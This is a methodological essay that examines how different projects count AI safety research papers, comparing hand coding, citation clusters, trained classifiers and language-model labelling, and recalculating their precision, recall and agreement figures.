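At the end of 2024, Concordia AI thought interest might have levelled off, because the monthly number of papers had been steady all year. If the later figure is comparable, output has since roughly tripled. Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition of the report in *AI Safety in China* on 14 July, along with an interactive website. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the new edition covers July 2025 to June 2026, and Chinese output has grown more than tenfold from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. Concordia's own figure for 2023 was about seven a month, which would make the increase sevenfold to ninefold.

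Even a consistent rule could exaggerate this growth. In early 2023, many researchers who worked on robustness were still testing image classifiers and other small models. If they have since switched to large language models, their papers now qualify for Concordia's database and add to its count, although the researchers may be doing no more safety work than before. To separate this shift from growth in safety work, Concordia would need to count safety papers on smaller models as well, many of which meet ETO's broader definition.

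Concordia's list of "key" research groups is even more sensitive to its rules. The list shrank from 13 groups in October 2023 to 11 in May 2024, although the number of papers was rising, because Concordia had raised its standard. A group now needed at least one researcher who had been among the last two or three authors on at least three frontier safety papers. Those positions usually go to the people who guide a project. By December 2024, 24 groups met the new standard.

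Concordia AI suggested that the increase from 11 to 24 listed groups could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. But the database covered about 13 months in May and about 20 months in December. If Concordia counted papers over the whole period, a researcher who published one qualifying paper every six months would have had two by May and three by December. Their group would then have joined the list without any change in its work. Counting only papers from the previous 12 months each time would avoid this problem.

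Coders also have to judge what counts as "Chinese". *The State of AI Safety in China* includes a ByteDance team among its 11 key groups, even though researchers in the United States did the relevant work. The later newsletter describes the database as covering papers "by Chinese institutions", which fits this case better than the earlier wording about Chinese authors.

### Judgement, missing papers and labour

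The main advantage of coding by hand is that people can consider a paper's purpose and context. They are much less likely than a keyword search to misclassify a paper because of an ambiguous word, and they can apply rules about a paper's motivation. They can also sort papers from organisations that do several kinds of research. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab accounts for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia's database. The lab also develops its own language models, so somebody has to judge its papers one at a time.

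Coders cannot find safety papers that are missing from the pool they are given. If the pool contains 60% of the safety papers in a corpus and the coders recognise 95% of those, the study finds only 57% of them. Perfect coders would raise the figure to just 60%. A high kappa does not show that the pool is complete, because kappa measures only how well coders agree on the papers they read. As with a keyword list, researchers can measure what the pool misses only with a separate set of known safety papers, such as the one that the reader of the company study supplied for interpretability.

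The work also takes a long time. If a coder spends two minutes on each abstract, the 2,783 candidates in *AI Safety for Everyone* take about 93 hours. The 102,329 papers in Roytburg and Miller's corpus would take more than 3,400 hours, or about 85 working weeks, and twice that if two coders each read every abstract. ETO, whose corpus is far larger, had people label only a sample and used the labels to train a classifier.

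One yearly survey covers technical research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks). According to its *Methodology* for the year to November 2025, the team collected about 3,300 links from keyword searches, the publications of some 120 safety researchers, online forums and other people's reading lists. A language model made a first selection but systematically left out some relevant work, so the team set the filter more cautiously and went through everything that remained by hand. The team estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year and expects that compiling the list manually will at some point stop making sense, even with help from language models.

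The final list had about 800 links, compared with about 300 the year before. Growth of 20% would have added only about 60 links, so most of the increase must have had another cause. The team says that it "looked harder" this time. The difference between the two lists therefore mostly reflects the team's extra effort and is a poor measure of how much AI safety research grew.

The team divided about 70 research topics among its members rather than having two people code everything independently. As a check, it asked 10 friends who work in AI safety to review the draft, and then 50 technical researchers to review the parts they knew best. Specialists are good at noticing missing or misplaced papers in their own subject, but they are less likely to question the boundaries of the field, since most probably learned those boundaries in the same community as the team.

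The same difficulty affects any count by a single group. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, the two people who argue for a wide view of the field also wrote the inclusion rules and developed the categories, so readers cannot tell how far the results depend on their idea of safety. A second team could find out by coding a sample of the 2,783 candidate papers twice, first with the original rules and then with its own. Differences from the original coding in the first round would show how much the rules leave to the coder's judgment, and the change between rounds would show how much the count depends on the definition.

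## Training a classifier on labelled papers

A team can label a few thousand papers by hand as safety research or other research, and use them to train a program called a classifier. Training finds patterns in the text that distinguish the two groups, and the classifier uses those patterns to score papers that nobody on the team has read.

A classifier can weigh many words together, so "alignment" can count for more next to "human preferences" than next to "image". But it reproduces whatever idea of safety its training examples reflect. Two 2022 studies chose their examples in very different ways, although only one trained a classifier.

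### Groups of papers that cite one another

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, sorted clusters of papers instead of single papers. The clusters came from CSET's Map of Science, which groups the research literature by citations between papers. Papers on the same problem tend to cite one another even when their authors use different terms, so a cluster can contain safety papers that a keyword search would miss.

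They took their idea of safety from a DeepMind overview, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a review of work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. They used these sources to choose three areas to look for: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which an AI system infers its goal from people's behaviour or feedback.

They then listed keywords for each area, such as "adversarial example" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out "distributional shift" because researchers use it throughout machine learning. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant.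 Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | making neural networks and other models interpretable | 3,521 | 86% |
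| Interpretability | extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | people teaching robots | 435 | 62% |

Each estimate could be wrong by about ten percentage points. The appendix gives different estimates for the last two clusters, 56% and 59%. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated share gives about 12,700 relevant papers, or 12,400 using the appendix figures.

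Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers with the more than 1.9 million in clusters that were mostly about AI. The ratio is 0.8%, and they concluded that safety might make up less than 1% of AI research. But the count covers only three areas, and they warn that many safety papers are probably in clusters they left out. For example, they dropped a language-processing cluster because only about 16% of it seemed relevant. This excluded its papers on how language models represent language internally, a subject that later became a large part of interpretability research.

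The count also leaves out one of the field's best-known papers, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), which turned general worries about AI into technical research problems. The paper belongs to a cluster of 1,268 papers that also includes philosophy and futurism. Toner and Acharya estimated that 41% of the cluster was relevant, but they described it separately because most of it was not technical research.

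Nobody can repeat the study exactly, because the clusters change as new papers cite older ones. CSET updated the map before the study came out, so the eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. Their nearest equivalents in the new map were only "fairly similar".

### A classifier trained on reading lists

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) took their examples from people who already followed the field. They started with a 2020 bibliography of alignment research and added papers from two other bibliographies, a newsletter and their own reading. This gave them 707 alignment papers on arXiv.

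Their list had surprisingly few papers from after 2019, even though posts on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, were increasing. They suspected that the list was missing recent papers, so they trained a classifier to find them.

The counterexamples were 1,679 papers that the alignment papers cited but that were not on the list. These are harder to tell apart from alignment papers than randomly selected papers would be, because researchers mostly cite work related to their own. Some may have been alignment papers that the bibliographies had missed, which would have trained the classifier to reject papers it should accept.

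Kirchner and colleagues used SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers, to convert each title and abstract into an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. Papers on similar subjects get similar embeddings. They then used logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that alignment papers tend to get high scores and the counterexamples low ones.

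The classifier was trained on 80% of the papers and tested on the rest. It achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, which means it would score a randomly chosen alignment paper above a randomly chosen counterexample three times out of four. Guessing would succeed half the time. The classifier also reliably rejected papers on quantum physics, which is a much easier test.

Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in arXiv's artificial intelligence section and added those that scored above 75%. They chose this cutoff after looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and inspecting individual papers. It gave them 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they started with, but they do not report what share of these were about alignment.

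The classifier's scores reflect the share of alignment papers in its examples, which was 30%. The share in arXiv's AI section is surely much lower, so a score of 75% does not mean that a paper has a 75% chance of being about alignment. Suppose the share there is 5% and the other papers resemble the counterexamples. The odds of picking an alignment paper at random are then 5 to 95, about one eighth of the 707 to 1,679 in the examples. A score of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1, so the paper's real odds are about 3/8 to 1, a chance of about 27%. The true chance may well be higher, since most AI papers are probably less like alignment research than the counterexamples were, but this can't be known without checking the 4,621 papers.

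With the new papers included, the number of alignment papers on arXiv grew as fast as the number of forum posts. Kirchner and colleagues had expected this, but misclassified papers could explain part of the growth. If the classifier wrongly accepts a fixed percentage of non-alignment papers, it accepts more of them every year as AI research expands.

### ETO's definition and hand labels

ETO wrote its own definition of AI safety with subject experts at CSET rather than relying on existing lists. It had staff test the definition on papers and revised it over several rounds. The definition is based on whether a system does its intended job without much harm, and most of the detail is in the rules for applying it.

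Papers often don't say what a system's designers intended, so coders assume that the designers did not intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. For example, ETO presumes that the designers of a credit-scoring system do not want it to discriminate illegally. If it does, it isn't working as intended, so research on preventing this counts as safety. The harm also has to follow directly from what the system does, so a paper on how widespread use of AI might destabilise some kinds of government does not qualify.

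| Subject of the paper | Does it count as safety? |
|---|---|
| Protecting a model from malicious inputs | yes |
| Explaining a model's decisions | yes |
| Reducing unwanted bias in training data | yes |
| Making a system follow a particular idea of fairness | yes |
| Arguing that one idea of fairness is better than another | no |
| Teaching people to use an AI system properly | yes |
| Building AI systems that coordinate well with people | yes |
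| Training a model without exposing private data | usually not |
| Using AI to detect intrusions into a computer network | no |
| Setting out an agenda for future research | no |
| Designing public policy to encourage safer AI | less likely |

ETO excludes intrusion detection because hackers would threaten networks even without AI. It also excludes privacy-preserving training, which it treats as part of how developers produce a system's inputs, unless the work directly affects how the finished system behaves. Both exclusions are hard for a classifier to learn. For example, a paper on attacking a neural network shares much of its vocabulary with a paper on using a neural network to detect attacks, but only the first is about safety under ETO's definition.

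Some rules leave coders a lot of discretion. Work on AI governance can count if it affects how systems perform, but research on public policy is less likely to count, even when it discusses safety. Coders reject unclear cases, which lowers the count. The rules also exclude research agendas, which would probably rule out "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each one as safety research or not. Some articles came from AI research in general, and others from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety papers were more likely. A random sample of AI papers would have contained too few safety papers. If 2% of AI papers are about safety, a sample of that size would include only about 56.

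Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. ETO does not report a kappa. If both groups labelled about 30% of the articles as safety, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, and kappa would be (0.75 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.4, which is on the border between "fair" and "moderate" on the usual scale. Both groups worked at the same centre and had the same written definition, so outsiders might agree even less.

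### Weak supervision

The 2,806 labelled articles were still a small training set for such a varied subject, so ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles. It used weak supervision, in which simple rules assign approximate labels to papers that nobody has read.

Each rule, called a labelling function, can vote that a paper is or is not about safety, or abstain. As invented examples, one function might vote for safety if the abstract contains "adversarial example", another might vote against safety if the title contains "malware detection", and a third might vote for any paper from a workshop on safe machine learning. A single function is too crude to classify papers well, but the combined votes of many can be fairly accurate.

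ETO divided its 17,806 articles into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%). It used the development set to write and test 83 labelling functions. Of these, 69 checked an article's title, abstract, venue or year for words, text patterns or date ranges. The other 14 voted based on which group of similarly worded articles a paper belonged to. ETO kept only functions with at least 74% precision on the development set. Some of these had been suggested by Snorkel Flow, the software it used.

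In the development set, 99% of the articles received a vote from at least one function, and the average was 5.3 votes per article. The functions disagreed on 10.5% of the articles. For instance, the invented functions above would cast conflicting votes on a paper about adversarial examples that fool malware detectors.

The software combined the votes into one "weak" label for each article. The published version of the Snorkel method estimates how reliable each function is from how the functions agree and disagree, and gives more weight to the reliable ones. ETO then trained a logistic regression model on the weak labels of about 12,500 articles. If ETO mixed the labelled and unlabelled articles evenly, about 84% of these were articles that nobody had read.

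A model trained on the output of 83 rules can identify safety papers that the rules miss, because it can learn from other words that appear in the same papers. If papers that mention "adversarial examples" also tend to mention "perturbed inputs", the model can identify a paper that uses only the second phrase. The model can also learn the rules' mistakes. If none of the rules covers some kind of safety research, most of those papers will be mislabelled in the training set, and the model will probably learn to reject them.

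The functions that use publication dates could exaggerate the field's growth. If they favour recent papers, the model might be more likely to accept a paper from 2022 than a similar one from 2012. ETO does not publish the date ranges or say whether the final model takes a paper's date as input. Even if its only input is the text, dates can still affect it indirectly, by leading it to treat recently popular words as stronger signs of safety research.

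Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that keyword searches can go stale. New vocabulary can also make a classifier out of date if nobody retrains it. ETO added its safety labels in May 2023, and its log of major changes does not mention retraining the classifier since. Research on the safety of language models has changed a great deal in that time. The classifier may recognise new topics by their similarity to old ones, but accuracy figures from 2023 do not measure how well it does this.

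### The published accuracy figures

ETO measured the classifier against the hand labels in the validation set. It reports precision of 73.1%, recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3% for safety papers. It also reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the average of the F1 for safety papers and the F1 for all other papers.

These results are respectable for a subject with such unclear boundaries, but they are less exact than the decimals suggest. If the hand-labelled articles were spread evenly, the validation set had only about 420, perhaps 130 of them about safety. With so few, chance could move precision or recall by about seven points in either direction. ETO also does not mention a separate test set. If anyone used the validation set to choose between versions of the model, the figures are probably a little too high.

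The hand labels are uncertain too. The second group of CSET researchers agreed with them on only 75% of the articles they checked, while the classifier agreed with them on about 85% of the validation articles (calculated in the next part of this section). The two sets of articles may have differed in difficulty. The classifier also had an advantage, because its developers had written and selected the labelling functions using the first group's labels, so it may have learned that group's labelling habits as well as the definition.

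The accuracy figures also describe only the safety classifier. An article can count as AI safety research only if a separate classifier labels it as AI research. ETO trained that classifier on arXiv papers, using the subject tags that authors choose and arXiv's editors correct, and then ran it on other articles published since 2010. Papers on computer vision, language processing and robotics automatically count as AI.

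A safety paper that the AI classifier rejects is not counted. Such rejections may be more common for some of the less technical topics in ETO's definition. For example, a paper on teaching doctors to use diagnostic software might look more like medical education than AI.

### Why the validation papers were not typical

ETO does not publish the share of safety papers in the validation set or the false positive rate, but both can be calculated from the four accuracy figures. Those figures are rounded, which changes the results by less than half a percentage point.

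1. The macro-averaged F1 is the average of the F1 for safety papers and the F1 for other papers. The F1 for other papers must therefore be 2 × 82.5 − 76.3, or 88.7%.
2. For every 100 safety papers in the validation set, the classifier found 79.8 and missed 20.2. Since 73.1% of the papers it labelled as safety were correct, it labelled 79.8 / 0.731, or 109.2, in total. The other 29.4 were false positives.
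3. Let *T* be the number of other papers that the classifier correctly rejected for every 100 safety papers. The F1 for other papers is 2*T* / (2*T* + 29.4 + 20.2). Setting this equal to 0.887 gives a *T* of about 195.
4. For every 100 safety papers, there were thus 195 + 29.4, or about 224, other papers. Safety papers made up 100 / 324, or about 31%, of the validation set.
5. The false positive rate was 29.4 / 224, or about 13%.

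For a validation set of 1,000 papers, the results would look like this.

| | About safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled safety | 247 | 91 | 338 |
| Not labelled safety | 62 | 600 | 662 |
| Total | 309 | 691 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate cannot be 13% across AI research as a whole. At that rate, the classifier would label 13% of AI papers as safety research even if none were, and more if some were. But ETO reports that only about 2% of AI papers are about safety, or about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023.

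The share may have risen since. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* introduced figures for 2019 to 2024, after improvements to the underlying data. Dividing one country's article count by its share of the global total gives an estimate of each new total. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles for the United States, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. For all AI research, it lists 459,932 articles for China, or 25%, which implies about 1.84 million. Safety's share would then be about 3%. The rise may be smaller than it looks, since "about 2%" could mean anything up to 2.5%.

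The share is 2% or 3%, far below 13%. Unless ETO changed the classifier or its cutoff after measuring its accuracy, the validation papers must have been quite different from ordinary AI papers.

This is expected given how ETO chose the papers. Many came from places that publish safety research, so even the papers that were not about safety probably dealt with related subjects. A paper on training more accurate image classifiers with noisy data is easy to mistake for safety research, unlike a paper on predicting crop yields, and a general AI corpus contains far more papers of the latter kind. The classifier's false positive rate must therefore be much lower on the whole corpus than on the validation set.

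This does not show that its precision is higher, because ordinary papers are also far more common in the corpus. The next table shows how precision would vary with the false positive rate if the classifier labelled 2% of AI papers as safety research and recall stayed at 79.8%.

| False positive rate | True share of safety papers | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 2.2% | 88% |
| 0.5% | 1.9% | 75% |
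| 1% | 1.3% | 51% |
| 1.5% | 0.6% | 25% |

Precision would stay at the published 73.1% only if the false positive rate were about 0.55%, roughly one twenty-fourth of its value in the validation set. That rate and the others in the table are all possible, and the published figures give no reason to prefer any of them. At a rate of 0.25%, ETO's reported share of 2% is slightly too low, while at 1.5% the real share is less than a third of what ETO reports.

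Recall could be different in the whole corpus too. Safety papers from specialist workshops probably use the field's usual terms, which makes them easier to find than safety papers in journals on other subjects, such as medical imaging. According to ETO, about half of the articles in its full collection have no abstract. If the classifier has only the titles of some AI papers, it will probably miss more of the safety research among them.

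ETO warns that the model sometimes produces false positives and advises readers to treat its numbers as estimates. But ETO gives no margin of error for the 2%, and it could not calculate one from the validation set alone.

### What a random audit would add

The most direct way to estimate the classifier's precision is to have people check a random sample of the papers it labelled as safety. If coders read 400 of these papers and found that 280 were about safety, the estimated precision would be 70%, give or take about 4.5 points. Of the 56,000 papers labelled as safety, about 39,000 would then be about safety. This method does not require knowing the false positive rate, because the sample would contain false positives in about the same proportion as the published count.

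Measuring recall would take more work because the missed papers are scattered among nearly 1.8 million others. If the published precision and recall were correct for the whole corpus, only about six in every 1,000 of those papers would be about safety. A random sample of 1,000 could easily contain three or ten instead, so estimates of the number of missed papers could range from about 5,000 to 18,000. It would be more efficient to check a larger share of the papers that contain safety keywords than of the rest, and to weight the results accordingly.

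CSET has used random samples to evaluate classifiers for some other topics. Aiken and colleagues built classifiers for papers on the development of large language models and on computer chips. They used a small set of labelled papers to write the instructions, then labelled a larger random sample to evaluate the results. A similar evaluation of the safety classifier would be much more informative than its current validation figures.

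People outside the organisation could also do the audit. CSET publishes the classifier's decisions for papers in OpenAlex, an open index of research, if the papers first pass a classifier for AI, computer vision, robotics or language processing. ETO's *Documentation* (2024) for this dataset describes monthly updates, and CSET (2026) released a version in May. An audit of these papers could show whether precision is closer to 90% or 30%, but it would not cover every paper behind the published counts, because OpenAlex is only one of ETO's sources.

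At least two people should label each paper in such an audit and record which rule they used to accept or reject it. If two coders disagree about a quarter of the papers, as CSET's researchers did, an estimate of precision could depend heavily on whose labels the auditors use. The recorded reasons would help separate papers the classifier got wrong, such as a study of ordinary intrusion detection, from papers that ETO's definition does not clearly include or exclude.

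## Having language models read titles and abstracts

ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles before they had a classifier that could apply their definition. Researchers who use a large language model can skip most of that labelling. They write the definition into a prompt, then use a program to give the model the title and abstract of each paper in the corpus and ask which class the paper belongs to. Roytburg and Miller used a prompt of this kind, but only on papers that had already matched a keyword.

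### The prompt as a definition

A language model can use context that a keyword search ignores. It can also follow rules for borderline cases, such as counting attacks on chatbots as safety but attacks on image classifiers as reliability. A trained classifier would need many labelled examples of both kinds to learn that distinction. To change a rule, researchers can edit a sentence and run the model again, whereas ETO would have to relabel articles and probably rewrite some of its 83 labelling functions.

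Without a training set, the count depends heavily on the prompt. The LessWrong post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* includes no definition of AI safety and no test of accuracy. Its author began with about 350 papers that Anthropic's model Claude had found, then collected about 8,000 that cited at least three of them. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it classified with confidence as AI safety. Omitting a definition and a test was reasonable for the author, who wanted a searchable database, but it means we know only that Claude accepted those 3,000 papers.

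A written definition does not fully solve this problem. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) reports Halterman and Keith's finding that when researchers define a concept in an unusual way, a model may apply the ordinary meaning it learned in training. "AI safety" has several ordinary meanings. A model told to count only work on highly capable systems might still accept a paper on self-driving cars, because many people would call that AI safety.

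Rewording a prompt can change the labels even if the meaning stays the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) compared several versions of a prompt about investors. Rearranging the clauses moved the results by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other versions, while swapping in synonyms moved them by about 3 points, which could have been chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found this sensitivity particularly in categories that call for interpretation. The effect on a count of safety papers would probably be smaller, because most machine learning papers are clearly not about safety. But safety papers are rare, and if they made up 4% of the total, a shift of one percentage point would change that share by a quarter.

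Clearer instructions help. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models and three PhD students apply the same instructions to texts from 14 political science studies. Except for the oldest model, the models agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, and they tended to disagree about the same texts.

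For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and explicit rules on what to include. Agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Most of the recent models improved too, although two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. Explicit rules mattered much more than prompting techniques such as assigning the model a role.

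*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends treating both the model and the prompt as parts of the measuring instrument, and comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt before estimating how common something is. In its tests on hate speech, two models made opposite kinds of error, so the choice of model could have raised or lowered the count.

### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a 2026 project, covers every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2026, apart from NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers. It put each paper in one of four classes:

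- AI safety, meaning work on frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which the team describes as roughly a 25-fold increase. The 2019 figure represents only nine papers, so if the model missed another nine that year, the increase was closer to 12-fold.

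The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper. Interpretability was the largest subfield, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses (286). Only nine papers were about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is misaligned.

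The team published its prompts, code and data, and its website shows the model's stated reason for accepting each safety paper. It revised the prompt until it considered the classification fair by its own criteria, and it acknowledges that the boundary between AI safety and neighbouring subjects is fuzzy. It considered scoring papers for their relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly.

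The team's account of the project does not report a human-labelled sample, precision or recall, or a comparison with a second model. Readers can look for false positives by browsing the accepted papers on the website, but they can't look for false negatives there because the searchable list leaves out rejected papers.

### A count in two stages

Silva and Oduro adopted the frontier definition to criticise it. They specify in their appendices how the model should classify subjects that could belong to more than one field.

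| Subject | Counts as safety | Counts as something else |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | attacks that extract data from large language models | training methods that protect private data (ethics) |
| Robustness | attacks on language models and agents | robustness of narrow vision models (reliability) |
| Interpretability | general insight into how models represent or reason, even from toy models | explanations for people affected by a decision (ethics), or explanations added to a narrow model (reliability) |
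| Social bias in language models | work that treats bias mainly as a frontier safety problem, for example through red-teaming | most other work on bias (ethics) |

A single rule can affect hundreds of papers. Interpretability accounts for 761 of the 2,182 safety papers (35%), so leaving out work on toy models could noticeably reduce the total. The privacy rule helps explain why the ethics class contains 949 privacy papers, more than a fifth of its total.

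The robustness rule can also exaggerate the growth of safety research, as in Concordia's database, because when researchers switch from attacking image classifiers to attacking chatbots, their new papers count as safety instead of reliability.

In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted all 69,290 papers into four classes much like the tracker's. Silva and Oduro wanted high recall, so they told the model to choose safety or ethics whenever it was unsure. The second stage could remove papers that the model had wrongly kept, but it could not recover those wrongly rejected. The model kept 8,374 papers, labelling 3,172 as safety and 5,202 as ethics.

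In the second stage, another version of the same model read these candidates with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of difficult cases. It scored how central safety or ethics was to each paper, and Silva and Oduro dropped papers in which the topic was only a side note. They kept 2,182 of the safety candidates (69%) and 4,226 of the ethics candidates (81%). Using the long prompt only on candidates cost about 81% less than using it on every paper.

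The second stage could not change a paper's class. If the model rated another class as a better fit, the program recorded this but kept the original label. If the first stage had wrongly labelled a paper on protecting a narrow image classifier as safety, the second stage might have confirmed the label, because protecting the classifier was the paper's main goal.

Silva and Oduro ran both stages at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves some randomness in a model's output. A borderline paper could therefore get a different label on a second run. They don't report repeating either stage with the same model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

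### Checking one model against another

To test the labels, Silva and Oduro had a second model, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B, label samples of the papers using the same prompts. For the first stage they used 400 papers, 100 from each class, and weighted the results to match the whole corpus. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89.

The test is less informative about missed papers. Only 200 of the 400 papers came from the two rejected classes, which contain nearly 61,000 papers. If 0.5% of the papers in each class were really about safety, or about 300 in total, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a sample of 200 contained none of them.

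On the second-stage decision to confirm or drop a paper, the models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Silva and Oduro explain that their model confirmed 77% of the candidates, so much of the agreement would have occurred by chance. This explains only part of the low kappa, because if both models had confirmed 77%, chance agreement would have been 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or 64.6%, and kappa would have been (0.85 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.58.

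A kappa of only 0.46 requires chance agreement of about 72%, which implies that Gemma confirmed about 91% of the candidates. For every 1,000 candidates, the results would have looked roughly like this.

| | Gemma confirmed | Gemma dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek confirmed | 765 | 5 | 770 |
| DeepSeek dropped | 145 | 85 | 230 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Nearly all the disagreements were therefore papers that DeepSeek dropped and Gemma would have kept. The models had the same prompt but applied different standards for what makes a concern a side note. Silva and Oduro also report Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that is less sensitive to one label being very common. The score is better, at 0.79, but it doesn't remove the difference in standards.

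Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when some texts are ambiguous, which can be roughly identified by disagreement between models. The lower end counts none of the ambiguous texts and the upper end counts all of them. In the table above, the range is 765 to 915 papers per 1,000 candidates, which would put safety and ethics papers together at 9.2% to 11.1% of the corpus. Silva and Oduro report only the single figure of 9.2%. They do not give the agreement for safety papers alone, and the second-stage sample included only about 100 randomly chosen safety papers, so a range for safety would be much less certain.

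One of the two researchers then labelled every paper on which the models disagreed. In the second stage, the researcher agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases, which supports the stricter standard. In the first stage, the researcher agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30 cases. All 18 were papers that DeepSeek had kept and the researcher would have dropped, such as papers on the security of narrow models. Such errors are expected from a prompt designed for high recall.

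Silva and Oduro do not say whether the reviewer could see the models' labels, which might have influenced the reviewer's decisions. A more serious limitation, which they acknowledge, is that nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed.

*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) used a better test for a similar task. Its three authors classified a random sample of 150 abstracts that a language model had labelled as biology and another 150 that it had labelled as something else, without seeing the model's labels. This let them estimate how often each label was correct. Each pair of authors also classified some of the same abstracts to measure their agreement with each other.

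Neither safety count includes such a test. If precision were around 85%, checking 150 of the accepted papers would be enough to estimate it to within about six percentage points.

### Why the two growth curves look alike

The two projects found very similar growth. Silva and Oduro do not give separate counts for 2021 and 2022, so the table combines those years.

| Year | AI Safety Research Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
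|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) |
| 2021–2022 | 79 of 9,672 (0.8%) | 126 of 16,935 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | – |

The two shares never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, and both nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Their growth from 2020 to 2025 differs more, at about ninefold for the tracker's share and thirteenfold for the other, because a small difference in the 2020 figures has a large effect on the ratio.

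The thirteenfold increase also depends on the second stage. Silva and Oduro report that the share of safety papers before that stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher in every year, and conclude that the first stage's preference for recall did not create the trend. A constant gap supports a rise of about six percentage points, but adding 1.5 points to the first and last years' shares makes the increase only fourfold, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

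On those figures, the second stage removed about three quarters of the safety candidates in 2020 but a fifth in 2025. Researchers may have treated safety as a side issue more often in 2020, but the models agreed least about which papers treated it that way, so the thirteenfold figure is less reliable than the six-point rise.

Smaller differences deserve even more caution. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that researchers could reach different conclusions by choosing different models and prompts, and that careful prompting did not prevent this. Silva and Oduro report that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213, but a slightly different prompt could reverse that result. A reversal is less likely for the machine learning and language processing conferences alone, where safety led by 1,255 papers to 836.

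The totals also hide some disagreement about what the safety papers are about.

| Subfield | Share of the tracker's safety papers | Share of Silva and Oduro's safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 28% | 35% |
| Alignment training | 20% | 18% |
| Adversarial robustness | 13% | 6% |
| Red-teaming | 12% | 19% |
| Safeguards | 9% | 6% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks that are hard for people to judge) | 7% | 5% |
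| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 2.4% | 0.5% |

Adversarial robustness and red-teaming together make up 25% of safety papers in both projects, so the models may just have divided papers between the two categories differently. The results for the early years are harder to reconcile. The tracker's team found that adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, while Silva and Oduro found that more than half of the 2020 papers were about understanding how models work. The tracker may have included some papers on attacks against image classifiers that the other project's rules exclude. If so, the two projects' totals for those years are similar even though they include some different papers.

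Even where the two projects agree, they are not independent. Both used DeepSeek models and a frontier definition. Each project has four classes, with nearly the same names, and all 17 of the tracker's subfields are among the other project's 19. Silva and Oduro say they adapted their subfields from published research agendas, but such a close match suggests that the two schemes share a more specific source.

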